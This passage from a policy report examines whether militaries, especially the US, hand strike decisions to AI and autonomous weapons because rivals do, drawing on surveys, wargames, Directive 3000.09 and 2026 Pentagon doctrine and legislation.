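Delegation is also less attractive if the machines are unreliable. In 2003 American Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft after the system misidentified them and its operators trusted it too much. An enemy would try to cause such mistakes. Stock traders have exploited trading programs whose behaviour they could predict, and an army could do the same to a battery that always fires at a certain radar signal. It could send cheap decoys with that signal and attack once the battery had run out of interceptors. A human operator might notice after the first dozen decoys that something was wrong.

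If delegation exposed Blue to so much deception that Blue got 0 instead of 4 when both sides delegated, Blue would have no reason to copy Red. Work overlooks this when he supposes in his question that the enemy's decisions are faster "even if they're bad". A fast, bad decision may be better than a good one that comes too late. But if delegating leads a state to shoot down its own aircraft, the enemy gains, and copying the enemy's method would be foolish.

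Horowitz thinks militaries understand this. They want weapons that work and that they can control, and they test them strictly. Doubts about whether tests can fully validate AI have already slowed its adoption in the American military. Leaders also dislike giving up control over whether a conflict escalates. These are strong reasons to expect caution, especially with nuclear weapons.

Scharre is less confident that caution will survive a race. Militaries accept accidents as part of their work, and more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020. Schedule pressure led the Pentagon to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition during development of the V-22, an aircraft with tilting rotors. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people, and development continued. The case shows that a military can cut tests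 short even when it wants a weapon to work, though the V-22 was not a response to a rival's aircraft.

The danger may be greatest while the technology is new. Horowitz expects that people will trust many uses of AI too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and will finally come to expect what it can actually do. Not every technology follows this path. But if a military delegates during the early enthusiasm and dismisses the staff who did the work, the accidents that destroy its trust may come only after the change has become hard to reverse.

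### Answers other than matching

Even if Red gains from delegating, Blue may have a better response than doing the same. Suppose a Blue missile launcher takes ten minutes to pack up and move after it fires. Red's officers need 15 minutes to find it and approve a strike, so they always miss. If Red lets software approve the strike, it needs only five minutes and hits the launcher. Blue could remove its own approvals and try to strike Red first, but it could also build launchers that move within four minutes, spread them over a larger area or surround them with decoys. The last three options give machines no authority, and most of them would alarm Red less than a faster strike force.

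Blue could also attack the networks that Red's machines depend on. Scharre told the Carnegie Council about a war game in which Western officers discussed advanced technology. An officer from a smaller Middle Eastern country said he would train his forces to "fight in the dark", then jam everyone's communications and electronics. His troops, unlike his opponents, would be used to working without them. Against small drones, Altmann and Sauer list jammers, lasers, microwaves, nets, fences and trained hunting birds.

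However, if Blue jams Red's radio links to avoid delegating, it could cut off Red's human operators and push Red toward the delegation that Blue feared. Jamming gives Russia the same reason to let software guide its drones. Decoys and dispersal leave the radio links intact, though Red might still want better software to identify decoys and find dispersed forces.

The alternatives to delegation cost money and may fail. Decoys become less useful as sensors improve, and a fixed port cannot be dispersed. The strongest case for using automation to match a rival's speed remains defence against large numbers of missiles, where armies already use automatic modes. But needing to automate that defence does not mean a state needs to automate attacks or the choice of which cities to defend.

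### An arms race or a competition to adopt AI?

Scharre denies that countries are in an AI arms race, a term scholars usually reserve for rapid growth in military spending. One definition he cites requires annual growth above 10 percent, compared with a normal 4 to 5 percent. An estimate for 2020 put American military research and development on AI at $5 billion, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. In the 2025 interview, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent. AI is also a general technology, more like electricity than a missile. He therefore describes a competition over adoption, in which the advantage goes to whoever works out how to use AI best, even if a rival gets the technology first.

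This view gives some reason for calm. If good use matters more than early use, a military can, in Jervis's terms, choose after its rival has moved and learn from the rival's first mistakes. It could build and test an automatic mode but keep it switched off unless a war required it.

One reply is that spending is a very poor measure of delegation. Changing a battery's normal setting from manual to automatic costs almost nothing, so an increase in standing authority would not show up in the budget. Scharre accepts part of this objection and warns of an "arms race in speed", using the term as biologists do for predators and prey, which adapt to each other without either ending up ahead.

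Altmann and Sauer are more worried about how easily autonomy could spread. Autonomy depends mainly on software, which other countries can copy or steal, so once a leading military deploys autonomous weapons, others are very likely to follow. This also weakens the case for being first, since the advantage won't last. But it could still be decisive if war broke out before rivals caught up.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a race but think that talking about one can create the danger it describes. Each side sees the other's faster investment as a threat and responds. They expect this pressure to lead people to give AI agents too much authority because the agents are fast. They see an early sign in Ukraine, where both sides use some drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Their argument is plausible, but these drones are weak evidence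 for it. Jamming could explain their use as well as talk of a race could, and Scharre said in 2025 that most drones in Ukraine were still remotely controlled.

### A setting that outsiders cannot see

A state can count its rival's ships and tanks from satellite images, but it is harder to tell whether the rival has delegated, because an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely controlled one. Altmann and Sauer doubt that inspecting the software would help, for the same reasons that make a ban on autonomous weapons hard to verify. Horowitz similarly says in Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* that limits on such weapons would be "extremely hard to verify" by traditional methods.

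This secrecy has two opposite effects on the pressure to delegate. A restrained state cannot easily prove its restraint, so its rival's fear persists. But a state that secretly delegates may not alarm its rival, because the rival doesn't notice. One side's delegation can prompt the other's only if the other side sees some sign of it. In peacetime the available signs are mostly speeches, essays, parades and purchases, which are poor evidence of who approves a strike.

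Assumptions about the rival's political system can substitute for missing evidence. An American who accepts Work's hypothesis that authoritarian leaders prefer automation may start with a *p* above 1/3 before seeing evidence about a particular weapon. Horowitz suggests that autocrats who distrust their soldiers could instead have a few loyal people operate large robotic units from central command posts. Anyone who counts this as delegation will overestimate the threat.

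Altmann and Sauer propose reviewing a weapon's use afterward instead of inspecting its software beforehand. Each weapon would carry a "glass box" that securely records what its sensors detected and what its operators ordered. If someone suspected that a weapon had chosen its own target, its owner would have to give the encrypted records to an international body. The records might show whether a person approved a particular strike, but they would reveal little about weapons not yet used. Jervis suggests dividing a large agreement into small steps, so that each side can see whether the other keeps its word before risking more. Two governments could begin by exchanging records from exercises with one type of drone.

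Such checks would not have to be perfect. Suppose Blue thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Red has delegated, and a check that never raises false alarms finds nothing wrong. If the check would have caught delegation half the time, Blue's estimate falls to 25 percent, which is below the 1/3 threshold for keeping human approval. A check that would have caught slightly more than a quarter of cases would also be enough. But if Blue has already delegated and going back would lower its payoff by 1, the estimate has to fall below 1/6, and the check would have to catch more than 70 percent of cases.

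## Do people in experiments delegate more when a rival does?

Americans are more likely to approve of autonomous weapons when told that another country is developing or using them. Support rose by about 15 percentage points in two polls and by 27 in another survey. But approving of a weapon is different from letting it make a decision, and the few studies of officers and crisis decisions found little evidence that people delegate because a rival has.

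### Horowitz's experiment of 2016

In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz published a survey experiment that gave 1,043 Americans different information about autonomous weapons. He recruited them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Among those who read no added context, 48 percent opposed the weapons and 38 percent supported them. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020) reports that fear of other countries or non-state groups developing the weapons made people more supportive of developing them, as did the belief that American troops needed them for protection. Both effects were statistically significant, which means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but they were not necessarily large.

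The design can show cause and effect because respondents did not choose which version they read, but it cannot show how the same people would vote or how an officer would configure a weapon.

Horowitz later described the result more strongly. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he told an audience at Colgate University that people's moral qualms "go away" when they hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology. A rise in average support does not establish this, because the average can rise while some people object as much as before, and people can accept a weapon as necessary and still think it wrong.

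Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that 55 percent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, criticized Horowitz's experiment in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Carpenter argued that Horowitz had tested only reasons to favour the weapons and left out civilian deaths and malfunctions. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others, and that he was testing how political arguments might change opinion, not measuring the public's conscience.

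Horowitz's question is more useful for understanding the ratchet, since officials do cite rivals when they ask for weapons. But, as Carpenter's objection implies, support might rise less in a real debate than it does among people who hear only one side, because opponents would answer the claim about a rival with warnings about accidents.

### Polls that mention a rival

In a 2018 survey of American internet users by Brookings, a Washington think tank, 30 percent wanted the United States to develop AI for warfare, and 45 percent did if adversaries were already doing so. Gallup polled 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 and found that 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled weapons, and 53 percent did if another country was developing them, as reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

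Morgan and colleagues at RAND asked about using autonomous weapons instead of developing them. They asked whether the US military could ethically use these weapons when the enemy was winning a battle without them, and then when the enemy was winning with them. They also recruited through Mechanical Turk, and kept 1,586 of 2,047 responses after removing careless ones.

| Survey | What respondents judged | Without rival | With rival | Increase |
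|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, 2018 | Developing AI for warfare | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Morgan and colleagues, research from 2017–18 | Using autonomous weapons when losing a battle | 40% | 67% | 27 points |
| Axios on Gallup, 2025 | Developing AI-enabled weapons | 39% | 53% | 14 points |

The larger increase in the RAND survey may come from the survey's wording and design. An enemy that is using autonomous weapons to win a battle is a more immediate threat than one that is developing them. The same people also rated both statements, so they could see the contrast and may have felt they should rate them differently. A randomized test would have shown each person only one statement.

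Danger can raise support for autonomous weapons even when nobody mentions a rival's weapons. *Adopting AI* (2023), which used American samples from 2018 and 2020, found that average support rose from 2.03 to 2.31 when the question described a situation of high importance for national security. The RAND comparison partly separates the effect of danger from the effect of a rival's weapons, because the United States is losing in both statements and only the enemy's weapons differ.

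RAND's respondents were much stricter about attacks in general. Only about 17 percent accepted missiles that search for and destroy targets without human authorization, and almost 70 percent objected. Yet on a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average rating of 4.1 to using an autonomous swarm against an enemy swarm that was attacking American soldiers. Destroying the enemy swarm before it attacked scored 3.9. Respondents may have thought that only machines would be lost, but a government whose drones had been destroyed might still retaliate.

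The enemy's use of autonomous weapons raised average approval by 0.8 points on the five-point scale among respondents who had neither served in the military nor worked in government, but by only 0.4 to 0.5 points among those who had done one or the other. The experienced respondents were already more willing to use the weapons, so the rival's behaviour affected them less. If officials resemble this group, polls of the general public may exaggerate how much a rival's delegation would change official decisions.

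Morgan and colleagues also interviewed 24 experts, some of whom discussed how threats might affect Russia. The experts doubted that Russia would take people out of the loop entirely, and one suspected that it did not trust its technology enough. The researchers themselves expected Russian concerns about autonomy to vanish if a war threatened the country's survival. Interviews can suggest motives to test, but these were foreigners' judgements, and the researchers had not surveyed Russian officers.

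### Fear or imitation?

*AI on the Battlefield?*, which reports a later experiment with 2,500 Americans, found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when respondents learned that either rivals or allies were already developing them. Fear of attack, the usual explanation, can account for the response to rivals but hardly for the response to allies. People may infer that a weapon is useful or acceptable if friendly countries are building it, or they may simply not want to be left behind. If so, evidence that a rival was holding back would not remove all of the pressure.

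Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. A government could therefore cite a rival to win support for a weapon without losing public support for a treaty. Some Chinese military writers similarly warn of an arms race while urging the PLA to hurry.

The wording of these polls matters too. Axios described the Gallup result as being about autonomous weapons, but the figures it reported are for "AI-enabled" weapons, which could include a missile that uses AI to recognize a ship after an officer has chosen to fire. People can also support developing a weapon without supporting its use. In a February 2026 poll question that did not mention a rival, only 21 percent of Americans supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49 percent preferred research without deployment, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say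 Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).

Nearly all of this evidence is American. One experiment, described in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, included respondents from China, the United States, Brazil and Germany. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The type of enemy had no consistent significant effect across countries, and Chinese respondents were the most supportive of autonomous weapons overall. But the experiment did not vary whether the enemy used autonomous weapons, so it does not show whether Chinese citizens would respond to American delegation as Americans respond to a rival's.

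### Officers who care more about precision

Officers are closer to the decision to delegate than civilians are. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed nearly 100 officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the American military draws its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system used in a large war against a strong opponent and rated how much they trusted it.

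The descriptions randomly combined nine features, including the system's precision, its autonomy, the casualties it caused and who regulated it. They also named another country adopting AI: an adversary (China or Russia), an ally (France or Turkey) or a partner (Israel or Saudi Arabia). Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how much each one changed the officers' trust.

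Lushenko reports that the officers' trust depended on precision, human control, casualties, mission success and international regulation. Adoption by rivals is not among these factors, although Lushenko expected trust to be strongest when adversaries were using AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko adds that a lack of oversight lowered trust even when the officers read that China or Russia was adopting the technology.

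This is limited evidence against a simple response to rivals. Each country appeared in only about a sixth of roughly 800 ratings, so a modest effect would be easy to miss. The officers were also volunteers from two colleges and do not represent the whole military.

Officers may delegate to a system they don't trust. An officer who distrusts an automatic battery may still switch it on because the alternative is losing. A rival's use of AI could change what the officer is willing to risk without making the software seem more reliable. Asking the officers whether they would remove an approval step would have tested that directly.

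Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 officer cadets in November 2023. They trusted the technology more than their future commanders did, and were more willing to accept less accurate systems if those systems contributed most to the mission. The cadets' attitudes may matter more in twenty years, though experience could make them more cautious.

### RAND's wargame in the western Pacific

RAND ran a wargame for its 2020 study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, in which players had to act rather than give opinions. China faced the United States and its allies in a future where all of them had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, describes the moves.

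The two sides divided the work between people and machines in opposite ways. China left many decisions to AI but still had crews on important ships and submarines, partly because it had modernized slowly. The United States and Japan mostly kept decisions with people and sent machines into danger. The crisis then developed as follows:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI decision-support system. The carrier was not modern enough for this to matter much.
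2. The United States and Japan held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China only watched.
3. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
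5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. They then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory, and the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, but two other causes are easier to see in the sequence of moves. The Americans did not understand why China's AI blockaded one port, and both sides found it easier to attack machines than people. China may have thought that sinking an empty cargo ship carried little risk, but people on the American and Japanese side chose a response that killed a submarine crew.

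According to RAND, the players changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment, which is particularly relevant to the ratchet. A government might switch its missile defences to automatic to show that it is ready to fight, just as it might move troops to a border. Rivalry would then have led it to delegate even if the rival had delegated nothing. Switching back could look like backing down, which would give the government a reason to leave the defences on automatic.

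However, the game contains no clear case of one side delegating because the other had. China did not copy the United States and Japan when they made their missile defences autonomous, and they left larger decisions to people even when China relied on AI for them. In RAND's analysis, this made their approach less likely to escalate the conflict, but it also let China take the initiative. Players who had lost that way might delegate more in a second game.

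A single game can show that a chain of events is possible and reveal causes planners had overlooked, but not how often the chain would occur. Another American team might have ignored the blockade, and there was no matching game without autonomous systems to show whether people alone would have escalated as far. The study also dates from 2020, before militaries had the language models they now use in planning.

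### A randomized crisis

*Algorithmic Stability*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, describes crisis games that added a comparison group. CSIS ran the games in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised "Green State", whose ally was in a dispute with the nuclear-armed "Purple State". CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups. One group had intelligence on Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had them but not how extensive they were.

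In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, economic, informational and military options. The two groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy or in how much pressure they applied. Both looked for ways to talk to Purple's leaders. CSIS concludes that these results run against the claim that AI creates a security dilemma and leads to unintended escalation.

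In the third round, however, after Purple launched large conventional attacks, the players who did not know its AI capabilities chose a significantly stronger conventional response to make up for their lack of information. The players who knew more chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. Uncertainty about a rival's AI capabilities may therefore be more dangerous after fighting starts than before.

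With so few players, the lack of a difference in the first round is weak evidence that none exists. The players also discussed the crisis in their groups, so one persuasive person could have influenced several answers. The game also did not test delegation. CSIS varied what players knew about Purple's capabilities, but not whether Purple let machines approve strikes. The menu let players choose how to respond to Purple, but not whether humans or machines would approve strikes in Green's own forces.

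### No test of repeated responses

None of these studies tests how two sides respond to each other's delegation over repeated rounds, or whether they return to human approval afterwards. CSIS scripted Purple's moves, so Purple escalated whatever the players did. RAND's game let both sides react, but it was one game without a comparison group. Survey respondents answered only once, and they were told as fact that a rival was developing or using a weapon. A real government would have only an estimate of how likely that is, which might not be high enough to make it delegate.

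An experiment could test the ratchet much more directly. Paired teams could each run an air-defence battery for ten rounds, choosing manual or automatic fire before each round. Researchers would randomly tell some teams that their opponent had switched to automatic and others that it had kept human approval. If the first group switched to automatic more often, that would be direct evidence that people delegate more when a rival does.

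Halfway through, the researchers could tell some teams in the first group that the opponent had gone back to manual, and charge some of those teams for retraining operators before they could do the same. If teams returned to manual when it was free but stayed automatic when it was expensive, the cost of rebuilding human control would explain why they kept delegating. If they stayed automatic even when returning was free, habit or a preference for the faster system would be a better explanation. Students playing for small prizes would be a poor substitute for officers in a war, so the experiment would be most useful with experienced crews, including some from outside the United States.

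## Has American policy moved toward delegation, and did rivals cause it?

American officials have done much more to speed up the military's use of AI than to change what a machine may decide. The published rules on autonomous weapons became slightly looser in 2023 and do not appear to have changed since. The most important recent step is a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but has not published. It reportedly anticipates that AI will start actions that people now start. Officials mention adversaries in several of these documents, but there is no public evidence that they loosened a rule because a rival had handed a decision to AI.

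### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", in November 2012. Its stated purpose was to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The directive lists coding errors, jamming and decoys among the possible causes of such failures.

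The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role, not by how advanced the technology is. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, it covers semi-autonomous weapons (human in the loop), human-supervised weapons (human on the loop) and fully autonomous weapons (human out of the loop). A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

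The directive bans none of these three kinds of weapon. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Congressional Research Service says means that people have to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but don't have to control it manually. In the example of the 40 drones, a commander might check that no airliners are due, limit the battery to one sector and switch it to automatic for ten minutes. That could satisfy the directive even though nobody approves the individual shots.

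The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* still sets substantial requirements. The military must test a weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the military must test it again. The directive also calls for controls that clearly show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform.

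Some weapons need a further review, in which three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to undergo it. Either no programme had met the criteria for review or those that did had received waivers. The Pentagon later declined to tell campaigners whether it had used the review, so it is hard to judge how much restraint the review imposes.

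Officials sometimes make the directive sound stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But the directive defines weapons that can operate with nobody in the loop and sets out how to get them approved. The official may have been right about current practice. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, knows of no report that the United States has authorized an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, although the Pentagon has not directly denied authorizing one.

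### Two new exemptions in 2023

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. It grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart for programme managers, a set of ethical principles and a working group to advise on reviews. Breaking Defense reported that experts thought these additions made approval easier, because officials now knew what they had to do.

The revision also widened the exemptions from senior review. The 2012 version had already exempted some supervised defences against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The 2023 version extended the exemption to networked defences with remote operators. If the network failed and the operator could no longer see the weapon or give it orders, human supervision would end without anyone having decided to end it, and Breaking Defense concluded that the weapon may still fire.

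The other new exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, provided they target equipment rather than people. The researcher Zachary Kallenborn gave the example of a robot dog that meets enemy tanks while carrying supplies. It could fire on the tanks even though they have people inside, and its designers would not have needed senior approval.

These exemptions are the clearest published change in authority since 2012, and they are small. An exempt weapon must still pass ordinary testing and allow appropriate human judgment. The exemptions concern defence, but Kallenborn noted that almost any shot by a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone.

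### Speed, contracts and a new command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 is mostly about speed. In a memo for the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's secondary name since 2025, he ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He started seven priority projects and gave each six months to produce its first demonstration. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers".

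Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) asserts that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. The published text does not support this. In it, Hegseth mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgment, although he orders officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the memo. In March the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as policy. The memo also had a classified annex, so the published text may not include everything Hegseth ordered.

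The strategy could still weaken human control in practice. One priority project, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". "Execution" could mean either passing an officer's order to a launcher or carrying out the whole strike. The 30-day deadline may also conflict with the directive's retesting rule. If a weapon depends on a commercial model and realistic tests take three months, the military can meet the deadline only by cutting the tests short.

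President Donald Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 also aims mainly at faster adoption. Trump gave Hegseth until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year, but no updated directive appears to have come out by early December. Trump also required AI systems to be "controllable", which he defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop could meet that definition without approving anything beforehand.

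Both documents weaken companies' power to limit how the military uses their AI. Hegseth wanted contracts to allow "any lawful use" of AI, and Trump wanted to ensure that no company could disable a system the military depends on. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons. Without such contract restrictions, the Pentagon has more freedom to delegate, but it still has to decide whether to do so.

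The military is also reorganizing how it buys and uses drones. In July Hegseth created a single post to manage uncrewed systems, reporting directly to senior leadership, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes as a way to bring military drone operations together. Under a memo of 30 November, the project's leaders are to consult Congress by 31 December, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

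A new command of this kind needs legislation. The project's leaders wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He would delegate to the people who run the command, and nothing in the reported memo lets a drone choose whom to attack. The authorities under discussion with Congress concern buying equipment and running the command somewhat like a military service.

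### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The joint targeting doctrine bears more directly on machine authority, because it guides how staffs choose targets and plan attacks. The Pentagon has not published it, so most readers know it through summaries of Bloomberg's June report. The summaries agree on the main points, but they are not independent, since they all draw on that report.

Under current rules, people initiate each action. The revised doctrine reportedly envisages a move to systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it. Suppose software flags 60 possible missile launchers in an hour and an officer needs three minutes to check each one, so the officer can check only 20. If a person has to start every attack, the other 40 targets wait. If the software starts the attacks and the officer only monitors, attacks on those 40 go ahead unless someone stops them, even though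 the number of officers and the quality of the software haven't changed.

If this became the normal way to strike, it would be standing authority. But the reported change may be narrower. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) says AI could start "certain steps" of the process under human supervision. The process includes both sending a drone to look more closely at a suspicious truck and firing a missile at it, so an army could let AI start every search and still require a person to start every attack.

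According to Sputnik, the doctrine goes further, stating that the speed of future war and adversaries' success with AI may require the American military to begin using fully autonomous systems. This is the closest any reported American doctrine comes to the ratchet claim, but the passage's exact wording is uncertain, and Amoussou's summary does not include it.

Even if the translation is accurate, the sentence is only a forecast that full autonomy may become necessary. It gives no date and authorizes no weapon, and a fully autonomous weapon would still have to meet Directive 3000.09. Neither reason in the sentence requires a rival to have delegated authority to AI, since a rival can succeed with AI while its officers approve every strike.

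Forecasts in doctrine can still have consequences, because staffs may buy software, train officers and design headquarters for the future they expect. Those choices could make the old method of command expensive to keep before anyone formally proposes ending it.

A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI tools do not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing present tools and the doctrine is about the future. But the statement can be true only if "AI tools" excludes an older kind of automation. Breaking Defense explains that the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems often have an automatic mode in which an overwhelmed operator lets the computer pick targets and fire.

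The answer also depends on what "select" means, because the Pentagon can say that an officer who approves the software's whole list has selected every target on it. Directive 3000.09 does not settle the question, because it regulates weapon systems, and a program that recommends targets may not count as one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

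Tan raises a related problem, in which a brigade sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before it arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks individually, on the grounds that they belong to the target group that people selected. If so, a semi-autonomous weapon could make many of its own choices without any change in the rules.

The April 2026 doctrine seems to put in writing a change that officials had already discussed for at least two years. In February 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, according to The Washington Times (2024). At the same event, Colonel Matt Strohmeyer described a move from human-driven decisions to human-supervised actions.

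Other recent doctrine adds limits. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) describes a new edition of the service's targeting doctrine, released on 1 May, which incorporates changes from the joint doctrine and adds requirements for reducing and responding to civilian harm. Some of the joint changes may come from an earlier edition. A service removing every obstacle to faster strikes would be unlikely to add these requirements.

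### Limits from Congress

Congress has passed three laws that make delegation easier to detect. The 2024 defence act requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain the reasons. The 2025 act requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives a review. None of these laws forbids a weapon, but officials who grant waivers can now expect questions.

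The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to go further. On 10 June 2026 it finished a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would put the requirement for human judgment and the directive's review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions:

- People must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control.
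- The system must record the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The Pentagon must keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI may not make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Much of the text follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The version from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) includes a way for people to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave illegally or in unintended ways. Putting the review into law would also protect it from Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, which can waive only requirements not set by statute.

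The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft also recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems, almost four months before Hegseth announced one. It would ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, but it leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from helping to target them.

To address the gap that the targeting doctrine exposes, the House committee's version of the bill would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This could bring software that recommends targets under the same rules as the missiles that hit them.

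The Senate bill had not reached the floor when NOTUS reported on it in June, and neither version appears to have become law by early December. If the Senate's rules pass, their effect will depend on enforcement, and the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds budget cut for the testing office that would check these weapons. In October a congressional watchdog reported that the projects it surveyed, which included target-recognition systems, did not always closely follow the Pentagon's existing AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

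### Testing whether rivals were the cause

Evidence that a rival caused a policy change should show that officials learned something new about the rival before the change, and that the other likely causes are not enough to explain it. A document that only mentions the rival does not show this.

| Change | Did officials cite rivals? | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Directive reissued, January 2023 | Only "changes in the world" | A ten-year deadline for renewing directives |
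| AI strategy, January 2026 | Yes, without naming any | Rapid progress by American AI companies |
| Targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Reportedly yes, their success with AI | Years of study, experience in operations, better AI |
| Presidential order, June 2026 | Yes, their weak human oversight | Slow adoption, reliance on single suppliers |
| Autonomous Warfare Command, September 2026 | Not in its reported mission | Slow procurement, cheap drones |

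The case that rivals drove American policy is weakest for the 2023 directive. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the revision, said the Pentagon's bureaucratic timelines had driven it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* also cites changes in the department and "changes in the world", a phrase that could refer to China, Ukraine or neither. The timelines explain why the Pentagon reissued the directive that year, but not why it widened the exemptions. Breaking Defense linked the exemption for networked defences to the Pentagon's effort to disperse its weapons. Enemy missiles are a reason to disperse weapons whether or not a person launches those missiles.

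Hegseth's January memo is full of competitive language, including "AI arms race" and "speed wins", but he also wrote that the United States already had a lead and that innovation by American companies was fuelling the race. The Pentagon's latest report on China, published 17 days earlier, described AI that assists decisions and contained no finding that the PLA had given up human approval. The memo reads more like an attempt to keep an advantage than a response to bad news about China. If that was the motive, proof that China was holding back on delegation would not have changed much.

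Trump made the most direct claim about rivals in his order, writing that competitors had used AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He gave no example and presented this as a fault. He blamed previous administrations' bureaucracy for slow American adoption and did not say that human approval had put the United States behind. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes that the order also aims to protect AI systems from foreign theft and manipulation, a threat that would exist even if China required human approval for every shot.

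The targeting doctrine is the hardest case to judge. Its reported text cites adversaries' success with AI, so rivalry probably had some influence on it. But the Joint Staff attributed the revision to years of study and lessons from various operations, and Amoussou adds that the revision took account of progress in AI. A spokesperson has reason to prefer a less alarming explanation, but Martell's and Strohmeyer's remarks in 2024 support the claim that the idea developed slowly.

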